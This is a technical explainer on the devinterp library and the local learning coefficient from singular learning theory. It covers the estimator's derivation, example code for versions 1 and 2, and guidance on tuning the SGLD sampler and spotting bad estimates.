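# The devinterp Python library: estimating local learning coefficients of neural networks

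## What the local learning coefficient is and how sampling estimates it

devinterp is an open-source Python library for studying how structure forms inside neural networks during training, and its main measurement is the local learning coefficient (LLC), a number for how complex a trained network is. Timaeus, an AI safety research organisation whose leaders helped to found a larger nonprofit called Resolution in 2026, makes the library; version 2.0 is *DevInterp* (2026), by Snell, Wind, Snikkers and colleagues.

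The LLC comes from singular learning theory (SLT), Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning for models in which many parameter settings give the same function. Bayesian learning starts from a prior, a probability distribution over all possible weights, and reweights it by how probable the training data is under each setting of the weights. The result is a new distribution over weights, called the posterior, whereas ordinary training produces a single network.

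### Why the number of parameters misleads

Classical statistics measures a model's complexity by its number of parameters, which gives far too high a figure for neural networks. Engineers can often delete many of a trained network's weights, or train a smaller network to imitate it, with little loss in performance. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, take such results as evidence that the amount of information in a trained network is only loosely related to its size.

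The model y = a·b·x, with weights a and b, shows the problem. If the data follow y = 6x, the settings (2, 3), (1, 6) and (12, 0.5) all fit perfectly, as does every other point on the curve ab = 6. The data determine only the product of the weights, so the weights can still move in one direction, along the curve, without changing the fit.

A statistical model is regular if different weights always give different predictions and its Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere. This matrix measures how strongly the predictions change when the weights move slightly in each direction. All other models, including neural networks, are singular.

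Subtracting the number of free directions doesn't fix this in general, because some directions are flatter than others. The loss may be exactly constant along one direction and rise as the fourth power of the distance along another. The second direction is very flat near the minimum but is still a constraint. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, has a zero eigenvalue for both directions, so it can't distinguish them. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang et al., 2024) gives this as a reason for preferring the LLC to statistics computed from the Hessian.

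### Definition by volume

Write w* for the trained weights and L(w) for the population loss, meaning the expected loss over the true distribution of the data. Draw a small ball around w* in which no point has a lower loss than w* itself. Now choose a loss tolerance ε, and let V(ε) be the volume of those weights in the ball whose loss exceeds L(w*) by less than ε. (In the discussion of the sampler below, the same letter ε means the step size. Both uses are standard.)

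As the tolerance shrinks, so does the volume, and in the simplest case it follows a power law:

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

The exponent λ is the LLC. The general law has an extra logarithmic factor, V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ·(log 1/ε)^(m−1), where the positive integer m is the multiplicity; the factor disappears when m = 1. With a lower λ, the volume shrinks more slowly as the tolerance decreases, so more low-loss weights remain near w* at a small tolerance. Halving an already small tolerance requires λ more bits of information about where the weights are.

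Lau and colleagues illustrate the definition with two loss functions of two weights. One is L = w1² + w2², for which the weights with loss below ε fill a disc of radius √ε and area πε. The exponent of ε in the area is 1, so λ = 1.

For L = w1²w2⁴, the loss is zero along both axes, and the low-loss region is a cross whose arms widen toward the center. Inside the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, its area is 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2). The first term dominates for small ε, so λ = 1/4. At ε = 0.0001, the disc has an area of about 0.0003, while the cross has an area of 0.76 in a square of area 4.

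The second answer also follows from a rule that needs no integration. When the loss is a product of powers of the weights, each weight with exponent 2k contributes the fraction 1/(2k), and λ is the smallest of these fractions. Here they are 1/2 and 1/4, so λ is 1/4. Most loss functions are not products of this kind, but by a theorem of Hironaka's, a change of coordinates can bring an analytic loss (one that equals a convergent power series near each point) into that form. The rule then needs a correction for how the change of coordinates stretches volume. λ is therefore always a rational number.

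At a regular minimum in d dimensions, the loss is quadratic in every direction. The low-loss region is an ellipsoid with every axis proportional to √ε, so its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2) and λ = d/2. The curvature affects only the constant in front, not the exponent. This recovers the classical parameter count as a special case. *Math for AI safety* (2026) states that in singular models λ is at most d/2 and often smaller. The model y = a·b·x above has d/2 = 1, but its low-loss region is a thin strip along a curve, with width proportional to √ε, so λ = 1/2. If the data follow y = 0 instead, the curve becomes two crossing lines, and λ is still 1/2 but the multiplicity rises to 2.

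An advantage of the exponent over the volume is that a smooth, invertible change of coordinates near w* doesn't affect it. Such a change can stretch volumes only by a bounded factor, which can't alter the exponent. Rescaling one layer of a network and undoing the change in the next therefore doesn't change the LLC, though it can change Hessian-based measures of flatness.

"Simple" here means simple for a given architecture. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with a contrived model that has one weight w between 0 and 1 and computes w⁸·f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)·f₂(x), where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. The identity function has a learning coefficient of 1/2 and the lookup table 1/16, even though the identity function is simpler by any everyday standard. The lookup table's coefficient is lower because the model computes f₂ at w = 0, and near there w can change a lot while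 w⁸ stays close to 0. The LLC also depends on the data distribution, since the loss does.

### From free energy to an estimator

Nobody can measure V(ε) directly in a network with millions of weights, and exact algebra works only in limited cases. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that finishes for every polynomial in two variables, and mathematicians have exact values for a few families of models, including deep linear networks (matrix multiplications with no nonlinearity). For other models, the learning coefficient has to be estimated.

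The derivation of Lau and colleagues starts from the local free energy. Let L_n(w) be the average loss on n training examples, and let φ(w) be the prior. Integrate exp(−n·L_n(w))·φ(w) over the ball around w*, and call the result Z. It measures how much posterior probability the neighbourhood of w* attracts, and the free energy is F = −log Z. Watanabe's expansion for large n is

F ≈ n·L_n(w*) + λ·log n

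with smaller terms left out. A rough argument shows where λ comes from. The exponential suppresses weights whose loss exceeds L_n(w*) by much more than 1/n. What remains is about exp(−n·L_n(w*)) times the volume V(1/n), and that volume is proportional to n^(−λ). Taking the negative logarithm gives both terms.

The expansion also explains why SLT treats λ as the complexity that matters for learning. Between two solutions with equal loss, the one with the lower λ has the lower free energy and so the larger share of the posterior. This is a theorem about Bayesian learning. According to *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026), there is some support for the hypothesis that stochastic gradient descent finds the solutions the posterior favours. The LLC describes the shape of the loss near w* whether or not that hypothesis is true.

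Rearranging the expansion gives λ ≈ (F − n·L_n(w*))/log n, which is useless as it stands, because the integral behind F is intractable. Two substitutions fix this. One removes the hard boundary of the ball, which is awkward for a sampler. In its place Lau and colleagues put a Gaussian factor that makes weights less probable the farther they are from w*. Sampling then takes place from the distribution

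p(w) ∝ exp( −nβ·L_n(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖² )

where γ is the localization strength and β is an inverse temperature. A large γ holds the samples close to w*. A large β makes high-loss weights rarer.

The other substitution replaces the free energy by an average. Watanabe proved in 2013 that if β = 1/log n, the average of n·L_n(w) over the posterior agrees with the free energy in its leading terms. Averages are what samplers are good at. Putting this one in place of F, and writing β for 1/log n, gives the estimator:

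λ̂ = nβ · ( mean sampled loss − loss at w* )

To see why this works, suppose the volume of weights with excess loss below E is proportional to E^λ. The density of weights at excess loss E is then proportional to E^(λ−1), and the sampling distribution multiplies this density by exp(−nβE). The mean of E under that distribution is exactly λ/(nβ), so multiplying it by nβ gives λ.

The temperature cancels in this argument, so any β would work for a pure power law. Current practice has moved away from the theoretical setting, β = 1/log n. With a million examples, that setting makes nβ about 72,000, while the example code in *DevInterp* uses 30. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) also treats n, β and γ as settings to choose. Real loss landscapes are not pure power laws, so the choice of β affects the estimate. A smaller nβ lets the samples reach higher losses, farther from the bottom,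 so the estimate describes the landscape at a coarser scale than the definition, which takes the limit as ε goes to zero.

### The sampler

The library's basic sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Welling and Teh introduced in 2011. It starts at w* and repeatedly changes the weights by

Δw = (ε/2)·[ −nβ·g + γ·(w* − w) ] + η

From here on ε is the step size. The vector g is the gradient of the loss, averaged over a random minibatch, and the term −nβ·g moves the weights downhill. The term γ·(w* − w) pulls them back towards the starting point, more strongly the farther away they are. The last term, η, is fresh Gaussian noise with variance ε for each weight. Without it the procedure would be ordinary gradient descent and would settle at the bottom of a basin. With exactly this variance, in the limit of small steps, the weights visit each region in proportion to its probability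 under p(w).

Traditional samplers of this family compute the gradient over the entire training set at each step, which is infeasible at modern scale. A minibatch gradient is a noisy substitute, but its noise is multiplied by ε/2 in the update. The variance of that noise therefore shrinks with the square of the step size, while the variance of the deliberately added noise η shrinks only in proportion to the step size, so η dominates when steps are small. For their bigger deep linear networks, Lau and colleagues used a million training examples, minibatches of 500 and 50,000 steps. One run therefore processed 25 million examples, where full gradients would have needed 50 billion. Each step takes about as much computation as a step of ordinary training. The sampler also records the minibatch loss, which it already computes for the gradient, as the value of L_n(w), so the average requires almost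 no extra computation.

An invented calculation shows the last step. Suppose a network has a loss of 2.0 at w*, the sampled losses average 2.5 once the early steps are discarded, and nβ = 30. Then

λ̂ = 30 × (2.5 − 2.0) = 15

A regular model with 30 parameters would also have a coefficient of 15. At a regular minimum, a network with a million weights would have a coefficient of 500,000, so an estimate of 15 would indicate extreme degeneracy. Errors in the mean loss are also multiplied by nβ. An error of 0.01 shifts this estimate by 0.3, and at the theoretical nβ for a million examples, the same error would shift it by about 720.

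### What the theory assumes

The definition requires w* to be a local minimum of the population loss, and the free energy expansion also requires it to be at least as degenerate as any nearby point with the same loss. Training usually stops before reaching a minimum, and researchers who follow a network through training apply the estimator at points that are plainly not minima. Hoogland and colleagues did this and obtained stable estimates with a strong enough γ. However, a stable estimate at such a point isn't necessarily the exponent in the definition, and estimates there can even be negative.

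The expansions hold as the number of examples n goes to infinity, and convergence is slow. At the theoretical temperature, the random error relative to λ shrinks as 1/√(λ·log n). Going from a million examples to a trillion doubles log n, which reduces that error by about 29%.

The theory also requires the loss to be a negative log likelihood. The usual training loss of a language model doesn't quite qualify, because it adds up predictions from overlapping stretches of the same text. Hoogland and colleagues tested a version without the overlap and found no significant effect on their estimates. Watanabe's proofs need the loss to be analytic, which it isn't for networks with ReLU activations, because ReLU has a kink at zero. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026), a mathematical study of this kind of sampling near degenerate minima, leaves networks with non-analytic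 activations to a separate theory. Another condition, relatively finite variance, implies among other things that all the best-fitting weights make the same predictions. It holds if some setting of the weights reproduces the true distribution exactly. Lau and colleagues write that it is unclear how reasonable this assumption is for real data.

The derivation also has an unproven step. Lau and colleagues show that the sampled average matches the free energy of the version with the Gaussian pull. They conjecture that, for suitable values of γ, this version has the same λ as the version with the hard boundary, and their experiments are consistent with this.

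Finally, the formula needs samples from p(w). SGLD has no theoretical guarantee of converging to that distribution on a network's loss landscape, as *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* points out. It is also hard to tell whether a run has converged when the true coefficient is unknown.

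## Running an estimate with the library

Most of devinterp's code produces sampled losses from a trained model, a dataset and a few settings that the user supplies. Calculating the LLC from those losses takes one line of code. Version 2.0 supports only language models, and its interface differs so much from version 1's that a script written for one must be rewritten for the other.

### One estimate in version 2.0

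The command `uv add devinterp` installs *DevInterp* 2.0 from PyPI. The script below estimates the LLC of Qwen2.5-0.5B, Alibaba's language model with about half a billion parameters. The variable `texts` stands for a list of documents.

```python
from datasets import Dataset
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM, AutoTokenizer
from devinterp.slt.llc import llc

name = "Qwen/Qwen2.5-0.5B"
net = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(name)
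tokenizer = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(name)

# Join the documents and cut the result into blocks of 512 tokens
ids = tokenizer("\n\n".join(texts))["input_ids"]
blocks = [ids[i:i + 512] for i in range(0, len(ids) - 511, 512)]
data = Dataset.from_dict({"input_ids": blocks})

estimate = llc(
    model=net, dataset=data, observables={"train": data},
    num_chains=4, num_draws=200, n_beta=30, lr=0.001,
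)
print(estimate["llc_mean"])
```

Much of the script prepares the data. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each identified by an integer. The devinterp library reads these integers from the `input_ids` column of a `Dataset`, a table format from Hugging Face, the company whose `transformers` library loads the model. All rows must have the same length, but documents vary in length, so the script joins them into one stream, cuts it into equal blocks and drops any remainder.

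The `dataset` argument provides the minibatches for the gradient at each SGLD step, so it determines which loss landscape the sampler explores. The `observables` argument lists the data whose losses the library records during sampling. For an ordinary LLC, both arguments use the same data. Alibaba hasn't published Qwen's training data, so any text used here only approximates it, and w* is only roughly a minimum of the sampler's loss.

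`lr` is the step size ε and `n_beta` is nβ. The script starts four chains from w* and records 200 draws from each. The values of `lr`, `n_beta` and the numbers of chains and draws come from the example in the package's README, which leaves the localization strength γ at its default. They are a starting point to tune for each model.

The result has three entries. `llc_mean` is the estimate averaged over the chains, and `llc_per_chain` holds the estimate from each chain. Both are worth printing, because the mean alone can hide a failed chain. If four chains gave 15, 14, 16 and 95, the mean would be 35, which is far from all of them. `loss_trace` holds the loss at every step of every chain, including the burn-in, and a plot of it shows whether the loss levelled off.

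### What a run costs

The number of steps in a chain is

num_draws × num_steps_bw_draws + num_burnin_steps

where `num_steps_bw_draws` is the number of steps from one recorded draw to the next. With one step per draw and no burn-in, the README's settings amount to 200 steps per chain and 800 in all. With ten steps per draw and a burn-in of 1,000, each chain takes 3,000 steps and the whole run 12,000, for the same 800 draws.

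Each step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, which together take roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. With a minibatch of 16 blocks of 512 tokens, one step on Qwen2.5-0.5B takes about 25 trillion operations. A graphics processor that sustains 100 trillion operations per second would finish the 800 steps in a little over three minutes and the 12,000 steps in about 50 minutes. Recording the observables takes extra forward passes, which add to these times.

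The README's example takes little compute, but 200 steps is a short chain compared with the 50,000 steps that Lau and colleagues used. The loss usually rises from its value at w* as the chain runs, and stopping the chain during this rise makes the estimate too low.

### Sampling once, analysing several times

`llc()` runs the sampler and then calculates the LLC. A user can also run the two stages separately. `sample()` does only the sampling and returns a tree of labelled arrays, which it stores on disk in Zarr format. `compute_llc()` then calculates the LLC from the tree. This takes more typing for a single LLC but is useful when someone wants several analyses of the same run, because `compute_bif()`, which calculates Bayesian influence functions, takes the same tree.

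The tree holds a separate loss for each predicted token at every draw. A block of 512 tokens has 511 predictions, so recording 16 blocks at each of 800 draws produces about 6.5 million numbers, or 26 megabytes at four bytes each. Recording 1,000 blocks per draw would take 1.6 gigabytes.

`sample()` can record losses on several datasets in one run. In the README's example, it samples weights using the training loss and also records losses on a dataset of computer code, using five batches of code per draw. Over 800 draws, this adds 4,000 forward passes. The recorded losses don't give an LLC for code, because the formula requires weights sampled from the distribution defined by the loss on code, and these weights were sampled from the one defined by the training loss. Estimating an LLC for code requires a separate run with code as the `dataset`.

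Susceptibilities also need multiple runs, one for each weight restriction (such as a single attention head), because the restriction changes which weights the sampler may move. Covering every head in a network with 144 heads takes 144 runs. `compute_susceptibilities()` takes one tree per restriction. A helper function selects the weights from a short label, such as `l0h1` for head 1 in layer 0, and supports more than 85 types of Hugging Face model.

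### How version 1 differs

Much of the existing code uses version 1, so a newcomer will probably encounter it. In version 1, the data comes from a `DataLoader`, the standard PyTorch object for serving minibatches of any kind. The user also chooses a sampler class, such as `SGLD`, and passes its settings in a dictionary.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | PyTorch `DataLoader` | Hugging Face `Dataset` with an `input_ids` column |
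| Main function | `estimate_learning_coeff_with_summary()` | `llc()` |
| Sampler settings | a class and a dictionary, with the key `nbeta` | direct arguments, with the name `n_beta` |
| Measurement | callbacks during sampling | calculation from stored losses |
| Reading the LLC | `result["llc/mean"]` | `result["llc_mean"]` |

The row on measurement shows the largest change. A callback is code that the sampler runs during sampling. In version 1, the LLC calculation is a callback, `LLCEstimator`, and *DevInterp* 1.3.2 includes a helper, `default_nbeta()`, that calculates a value of nβ from the `DataLoader`. Users could write callbacks for other quantities, such as the loss on each input, but had to do so before the run. Version 2 stores the loss on every token, so users can decide after the run which quantities to calculate from the losses. But a callback can also measure quantities that can't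 be recovered from stored losses, such as the sampler's acceptance rate.

### Which models work with which version

Version 2 is built for autoregressive language models, which predict each token from the tokens before it. The model must take `input_ids` and return logits, the raw scores for each possible next token. Models from Hugging Face and from TransformerLens, a library for interpretability research, do this. A custom transformer also works if it returns the logits as a plain tensor or in a `.logits` attribute. The default loss is next-token cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

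A user can replace this loss through the `loss_fn` argument. The function receives the model and the tokens and must return one loss for each predicted token, as an array of shape (batch, seq_len − 1). This is enough for many small experiments. For example, a transformer might learn addition from sequences of four tokens: two numbers, an equals sign and the answer. The default loss would also score the model on guessing the second number from the first, which is impossible if the numbers are random. A custom `loss_fn` can set the loss for the first two predictions to zero. If the library then averages over all three positions, the result is a third of the loss on the answer, so nβ must be three times as large to give the same sampling distribution as the answer loss alone.

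An image classifier has no tokens, and neither does a deep linear network whose inputs are vectors of real numbers. For these models, version 2 offers a lower-level function, `sample_single_chain()`, which accepts the user's own code for evaluating the model. Each call runs one chain, so the user may have to combine the chains and calculate the LLC by hand.

Version 1.3.2 is usually the easier choice here. `pip install devinterp==1.3.2` installs it, preferably in a separate Python environment because versions 1 and 2 share a package name. In version 1, the user supplies an `evaluate` function that takes the model and a batch in any form and returns a loss. The package includes ready-made functions for mean squared error and cross-entropy. This flexibility also helps with checking the method, because deep linear networks have known LLCs and version 2 has no direct way to handle them.

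### Notebooks and reading

The version 2 README points to one worked example, `quickstart.py`, which computes the LLC and susceptibilities of Qwen2.5-0.5B. It also links to a guide on choosing the sampler's settings.

Version 1 has more teaching material, in notebooks that mix text with runnable code. *DevInterp* 1.2.0 links to copies that open in Colab, Google's service for running notebooks in a web browser. The grokking notebook tracks the LLC of a small network as it trains on modular addition. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and only much later gets new ones right. This notebook also has a short guide to choosing settings, a subject the calibration notebook covers too. The diagnostics notebook is for more advanced use.

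These notebooks were written for version 1 and should be run with 1.3.2, because version 2 replaced version 1's functions and data format. Adapting them to version 2 would require changing the data, the main call and the code that reads the results. The grokking network would also need a loss like the one for addition above.

The documentation website is older still. *Welcome to devinterp's documentation!* (van Wingerden, Hoogland and Wang, 2024) describes a package that works with transformers only if the user wraps the model in a small adapter class. Its minimal example also doesn't match 1.3.2. It sets a `temperature` and fetches the result with `sample()`, while the later README uses `nbeta` and `get_results()`. The site's reference pages are still useful for looking up version 1 tools, such as the one in Timaeus' *devinterp package* for sweeping over step sizes and temperatures.

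The Timaeus site's learning page, *Learn about SLT*, has background reading for engineers and a separate path for mathematicians. Engineers start with the paper by Lau and colleagues and an informal explanation by Hoogland and van Wingerden, *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*. The list also includes a paper by Furman and Lau that checks the accuracy of LLC estimates on deep linear networks. Engineers then work through the notebooks, read summaries of the main research papers, and estimate LLCs for their own models.

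The resources for mathematicians are a series of posts by Liam Carroll, pen-and-paper exercises by Zach Furman and two textbooks by Watanabe. The 2009 textbook contains the full proofs and is difficult to read. The 2018 textbook has exercises and covers the case where no setting of the weights reproduces the true distribution, which is the realistic case for neural networks.

*Learning coefficient estimation*, a tutorial on the forum LessWrong, shows the estimator in code without the library. It builds on Watanabe's work and shows that the calculation takes only a line or two of code. It leaves out the details of sampling, which cause most of the practical difficulty.

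### Releases and authorship

Stan van Wingerden, Jesse Hoogland and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel announced Timaeus, an organisation working on singular learning theory and developmental interpretability, in *Announcing Timaeus* in October 2023. The first release of the library, *DevInterp* 0.0.1, included `estimate_learning_coeff_with_summary()`. According to Timaeus' *Releases*, version 0.2.0 of February 2024 renamed the localization setting, which very old scripts call "elasticity".

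Version 1.0 followed in July 2024 and introduced a first version of the refined LLC and the `evaluate` functions, which made the package compatible with transformers. Version 1.1, in August, replaced temperature with nβ as the standard setting and added basic support for TPUs, Google's processors for machine learning.

In January 2025, version 1.3 added a general sampler, `SGMCMC`, which covers the earlier SGLD and SGNHT samplers and supports other update rules, such as one based on the optimizer RMSProp. The old sampler classes still work in 1.3 but produce a warning. Version 1.3.0 also corrected how the library sets random seeds across chains, so older scripts won't reproduce their earlier numbers exactly, even with the same seed. Two small fixes on the same day led to 1.3.2.

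The newest release on PyPI is 2.0.0, from 2026. Most of its code for sampling, LLCs, susceptibilities and Bayesian influence functions is a port of software Timaeus developed for its own research. Its citation lists ten authors, including the four main contributors to version 1: van Wingerden, Hoogland, George Wang and William Zhou. The version 1 README warned that LLC estimation is "more of an art than a science". Version 2 replaces this with a warning that all sampling is sensitive to its settings.

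The citation still credits Timaeus, although a 2026 paper may list the same people under Resolution. Resolution launched as a separate organisation called Sequent, with founders from Timaeus and from the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute. Irving explains in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that it changed its name two weeks later because a startup was already called Sequent. A job notice in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* later reported that Resolution had merged with Timaeus.

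## Choosing the sampler's settings and detecting a bad estimate

An LLC estimate depends on the sampler's settings as well as on the network, and bad settings can produce a wrong estimate that looks reasonable. A model with one weight shows most of the effects of these settings, because its estimate has an exact formula.

### Step size and localization in one direction

Let the loss be aw²/2, where a is the curvature and w* = 0. This is a regular minimum in one dimension, so the true coefficient is ½. In the SGLD update, each step multiplies w by 1 − εk/2, where k = nβa + γ, and then adds noise of variance ε. After many steps the variance of w settles at 1/(k(1 − εk/4)), and the estimator returns

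λ̂ = ½ · (nβa/k) / (1 − εk/4)

The fraction nβa/k is the error from the localizing pull, which keeps w too close to w* and lowers the estimate. The denominator is the error from taking steps of finite length, which spreads the samples too widely and raises it. For nβ = 30, a = 1 and γ = 10:

| Step size ε | Estimate (truth 0.5) |
|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0.375 |
| 0.025 | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | none: the chain diverges |

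The estimate at ε = 0.025 is correct only because the two errors happen to cancel. With the same settings and a curvature of 2, the estimate is 0.76.

*Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) derives the same step-size error and checks it by simulation. At two step sizes, the formula gives 0.526 and 0.556, and the simulated chains gave 0.528 and 0.555.

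A network's curvature varies greatly between directions. The pull halves the contribution of any direction whose curvature equals γ/(nβ) and nearly eliminates the contribution of much flatter directions. A smaller γ reduces this error but lets the samples spread farther. In a completely flat direction, their standard deviation is 1/√γ per weight, which is 0.32 for γ = 10 and 1 for γ = 1.

The direction of highest curvature limits the step size. At the README's settings, ε = 0.001 and nβ = 30, a chain diverges if the curvature in any direction exceeds about 133.

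### Chain length and burn-in

The chain starts at w*, where the loss is lowest, and the mean loss in one direction takes roughly 1/(εk) steps to approach its final value, so flat directions settle more slowly than steep ones. For a network with curvatures of 100 and 0.01, nβ = 30 and γ = 1, keeping the step-size error near 5% in the steep direction requires ε ≈ 0.00007. The flat direction then needs about 11,500 steps to settle.

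Discarding a burn-in removes the early part of this climb from the average, but the estimate is still too low if the loss keeps climbing afterwards. Lau and colleagues discarded the first 90% of each chain in their tests on deep linear networks. They warn that even a slow upward slope in the loss trace can mean a serious underestimate. Running extra steps takes longer but does no other harm, provided that the chain stays near w*.

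### Temperature

For 10,000 examples, the theoretical setting nβ = n/log n is about 1,086. The README uses 30, so the sampler runs at a much higher temperature. If the true coefficient is 15, the average excess loss is 0.5 at nβ = 30 and 0.014 at nβ = 1,086.

The loss 0.05w² + w⁴ shows why the hotter, coarser measurement can give a different answer. Very close to zero, the quadratic term dominates and the LLC is ½, but farther out the loss behaves like w⁴, whose LLC is ¼. Perfect sampling with no pull gives 0.41 at nβ = 1,086 and 0.29 at nβ = 30. Both values are correct at their own scale, so estimates made at different temperatures aren't comparable.

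A lower nβ also makes sampling easier. The quadratic formula multiplies the step size ε by nβ, so a tenfold increase in nβ calls for a step size about ten times smaller. This explains much of the spread in published step sizes. For example, Lau and colleagues used ε = 0.00000002 for their largest networks, with an nβ of about 72,000.

### Batch size

Small minibatches make the gradient noisier, which acts like a higher temperature. If the gradient varies between examples with standard deviation σ, a minibatch of m examples adds noise whose variance is ε(nβ)²σ²/(4m) times that of the noise SGLD adds on purpose, where ε is the step size. With σ = 1, m = 16 and ε = 0.001, this ratio is 0.014 at nβ = 30 but about 18 at nβ = 1,086. The chain at nβ = 1,086 would be useless without a much smaller step or a much larger batch.

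Batch size also affects the baseline that the estimator subtracts, which is the loss at w*. A longer chain doesn't reduce an error in this baseline. The pseudocode of Lau and colleagues avoids the problem by computing the baseline on the whole dataset.

### A calibration procedure

The steps below combine the recommendations of Lau and colleagues with the consequences of the quadratic example.

1. Pick one trained checkpoint, usually the last, and start with a γ between 1 and 10.
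2. Run short estimates over a grid of ε and nβ. In version 1, Timaeus provides `EpsilonBetaAnalyzer` for this. By default it tries eight values of each, with ε between 0.000001 and 0.01, and shows the 64 results as a scatter plot. In version 2, a loop around `llc()` does the same job.
3. For each nβ, look for a range of ε over which the estimate barely changes. Below this range the chains haven't had time to settle, and above it the step-size error takes over.
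4. Change γ by a factor of a few and repeat. A stable range of ε doesn't rule out an error from the pull: in the quadratic example, the estimate is stable at 0.375 for all small ε.
5. Run longer chains at the chosen settings, extend them until the loss trace is flat, and set the burn-in to cover the climb. Check that the separate chains agree.
6. Keep these settings for every checkpoint and every network in the comparison.

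The last step matters because most uses of the LLC compare networks, and a change of settings can look like a change in the network. Lau and colleagues calibrated once for each set of experiments on ResNet18, an image classifier, and reused the settings at every checkpoint. They manually removed the few chains that diverged or gave negative estimates. Curvature changes during training, so it is worth testing the settings on an early and a middle checkpoint before starting a long series.

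### The acceptance rate

Lau and colleagues strongly recommend also checking the step size with a method borrowed from the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA). MALA proposes the same kind of step as SGLD, then randomly accepts or rejects it with a probability chosen to correct the step-size error exactly. SGLD accepts all its steps, but the user can still calculate how often MALA would have accepted them.

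Write U(w) = nβ·L_n(w) + (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖² for the quantity the sampler tries to keep low. For a step from w to w′, the acceptance probability is

min( 1, exp(U(w) − U(w′)) · q(w | w′) / q(w′ | w) )

where q(w′ | w) is the probability density of proposing w′ from w, proportional to

exp( −‖w′ − w + (ε/2)·∇U(w)‖² / (2ε) )

The recommended average acceptance rate is between 0.9 and 0.95. A rate below this range calls for a smaller step, and a rate above it allows a larger step, which would save time. The appendix by Lau and colleagues mistakenly reverses these two adjustments. Calculating the rate on one step in twenty is enough.

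Version 1 includes a callback, `MalaAcceptanceRate`, that computes the acceptance rate. It compares the loss on one minibatch with the loss on the next, so differences between minibatches also lower the rate. If minibatch losses vary with a standard deviation of 0.05 and nβ = 30, these differences alone reduce the average rate to about 0.66, even with a perfect step size. The recommended range therefore suits large batches or data with little noise. A high rate doesn't show that a chain has run long enough, since tiny steps give a rate close to 1 even when the chain has hardly left w*.

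### Signs of a bad run

| Sign | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Negative estimate | w* isn't near a minimum, or the chain drifted to weights with a lower loss | Train further, reduce ε, shorten the chain or raise γ |
| Loss trace still rising at the end | Too few steps, or ε too small | Lengthen the chain and the burn-in |
| Spikes in the loss trace | ε too large for the steepest directions | Reduce ε |
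| NaN, the marker for failed arithmetic | The chain diverged | Reduce ε and add steps to compensate |
| Estimate above half the number of weights | ε far too large | Reduce ε |
| Chains that disagree | Chains too short, or one became unstable | Compare their traces |
| Estimate that falls sharply as γ rises | The pull outweighs the loss | Reduce γ |

Negative estimates are common early in training, when the loss still slopes. On a constant slope with gradient g, the chain moves downhill until the pull toward w* stops it, and Cai calculates that the estimate is −(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ. With nβ = 30, γ = 10 and a gradient of length 0.5, that is −22.5. Raising γ to 100 changes the estimate to −2.25 without bringing w* any closer to a minimum. When Cai trained small networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the usual estimator averaged −3,161 after one epoch and turned positive only between epochs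 8 and 9.

If a chain diverges or moves into a region of lower loss, Lau and colleagues recommend setting γ between 1 and 10, gradually reducing the step size and lengthening the chain. They used γ = 100 themselves for a small transformer and for a network trained on MNIST, so the range isn't a fixed rule.

### Tests against known coefficients

Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tuned the sampler by hand for five kinds of small model. The step sizes differ by a factor of 300:

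| Model | ε | γ | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition (grokking) | 0.003 | 5 | 500 |
| Toy models of superposition | 0.0005 | 1 | 400 |
| Polynomial regression | 0.001 | 1 | 2,000 |
| Low-rank linear network | 0.001 | 1 | 2,000 |
| Autoencoder | 0.00001 | 1 | 2,000 |

Theory gives the learning coefficient for two of these models. For linear networks of rank r with 100 inputs and outputs, it should be 100r − 0.5r², and the estimates followed 87.3r − 0.43r². The estimates have the predicted quadratic form, but both terms are 13 to 14% too small.

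The estimates were worse for polynomial regression. The learning coefficient should be about half the degree, but the estimates were lower, especially for inputs from a narrow interval. The pull is a likelier cause than the one Lakkapragada proposes. When inputs lie between −0.5 and 0.5, the curvature for the coefficient of x²⁰ is around 10⁻¹⁴, so a γ of 1 erases its contribution. Narrower intervals make these curvatures even smaller, which is consistent with the lower estimates there. Above degree 500, the polynomials also had more coefficients than the 500 training examples could determine. Lakkapragada suggests instead that the model is singular because different polynomials can agree on a restricted interval, but two different polynomials can't agree on a whole interval.

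Deep linear networks allow tests at a realistic size. Lau and colleagues generated 545 of them at random, in six size classes from about a thousand to 100 million weights, and tuned the sampler once per class. The estimates followed the theoretical values closely across the range, and they stayed accurate when the chain started from weights found by ordinary training, as it does in practice. Some chains in the larger classes diverged, and low acceptance rates in others suggested that one setting per class didn't suit every network.

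They also compared SGLD with MALA on a small ReLU network, using between 100 and 100,000 examples. The two methods agreed throughout, so using minibatches did not visibly harm the results there.

### Which sampler works best

The theoretical value in those tests was the smallest coefficient any perfect solution of the task can have, so the coefficient at the weights tested could have been higher. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) fixes this by constructing weights whose exact local coefficient is known. Some are "special" weights, the most degenerate solutions, in networks of about 100,000 to 100 million parameters. Others are "generic" weights, which are usually less degenerate. The networks with generic weights have at most about 10,000 parameters because their exact coefficients take so much computation.

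The benchmark compares five samplers:

- SGLD
- RMSPropSGLD, which divides each weight's step size by the recent typical size of its gradient
- AdamSGLD, which does the same and also averages the gradient over recent steps
- SGHMC, which adds momentum
- SGNHT, which adds momentum with friction that adjusts itself

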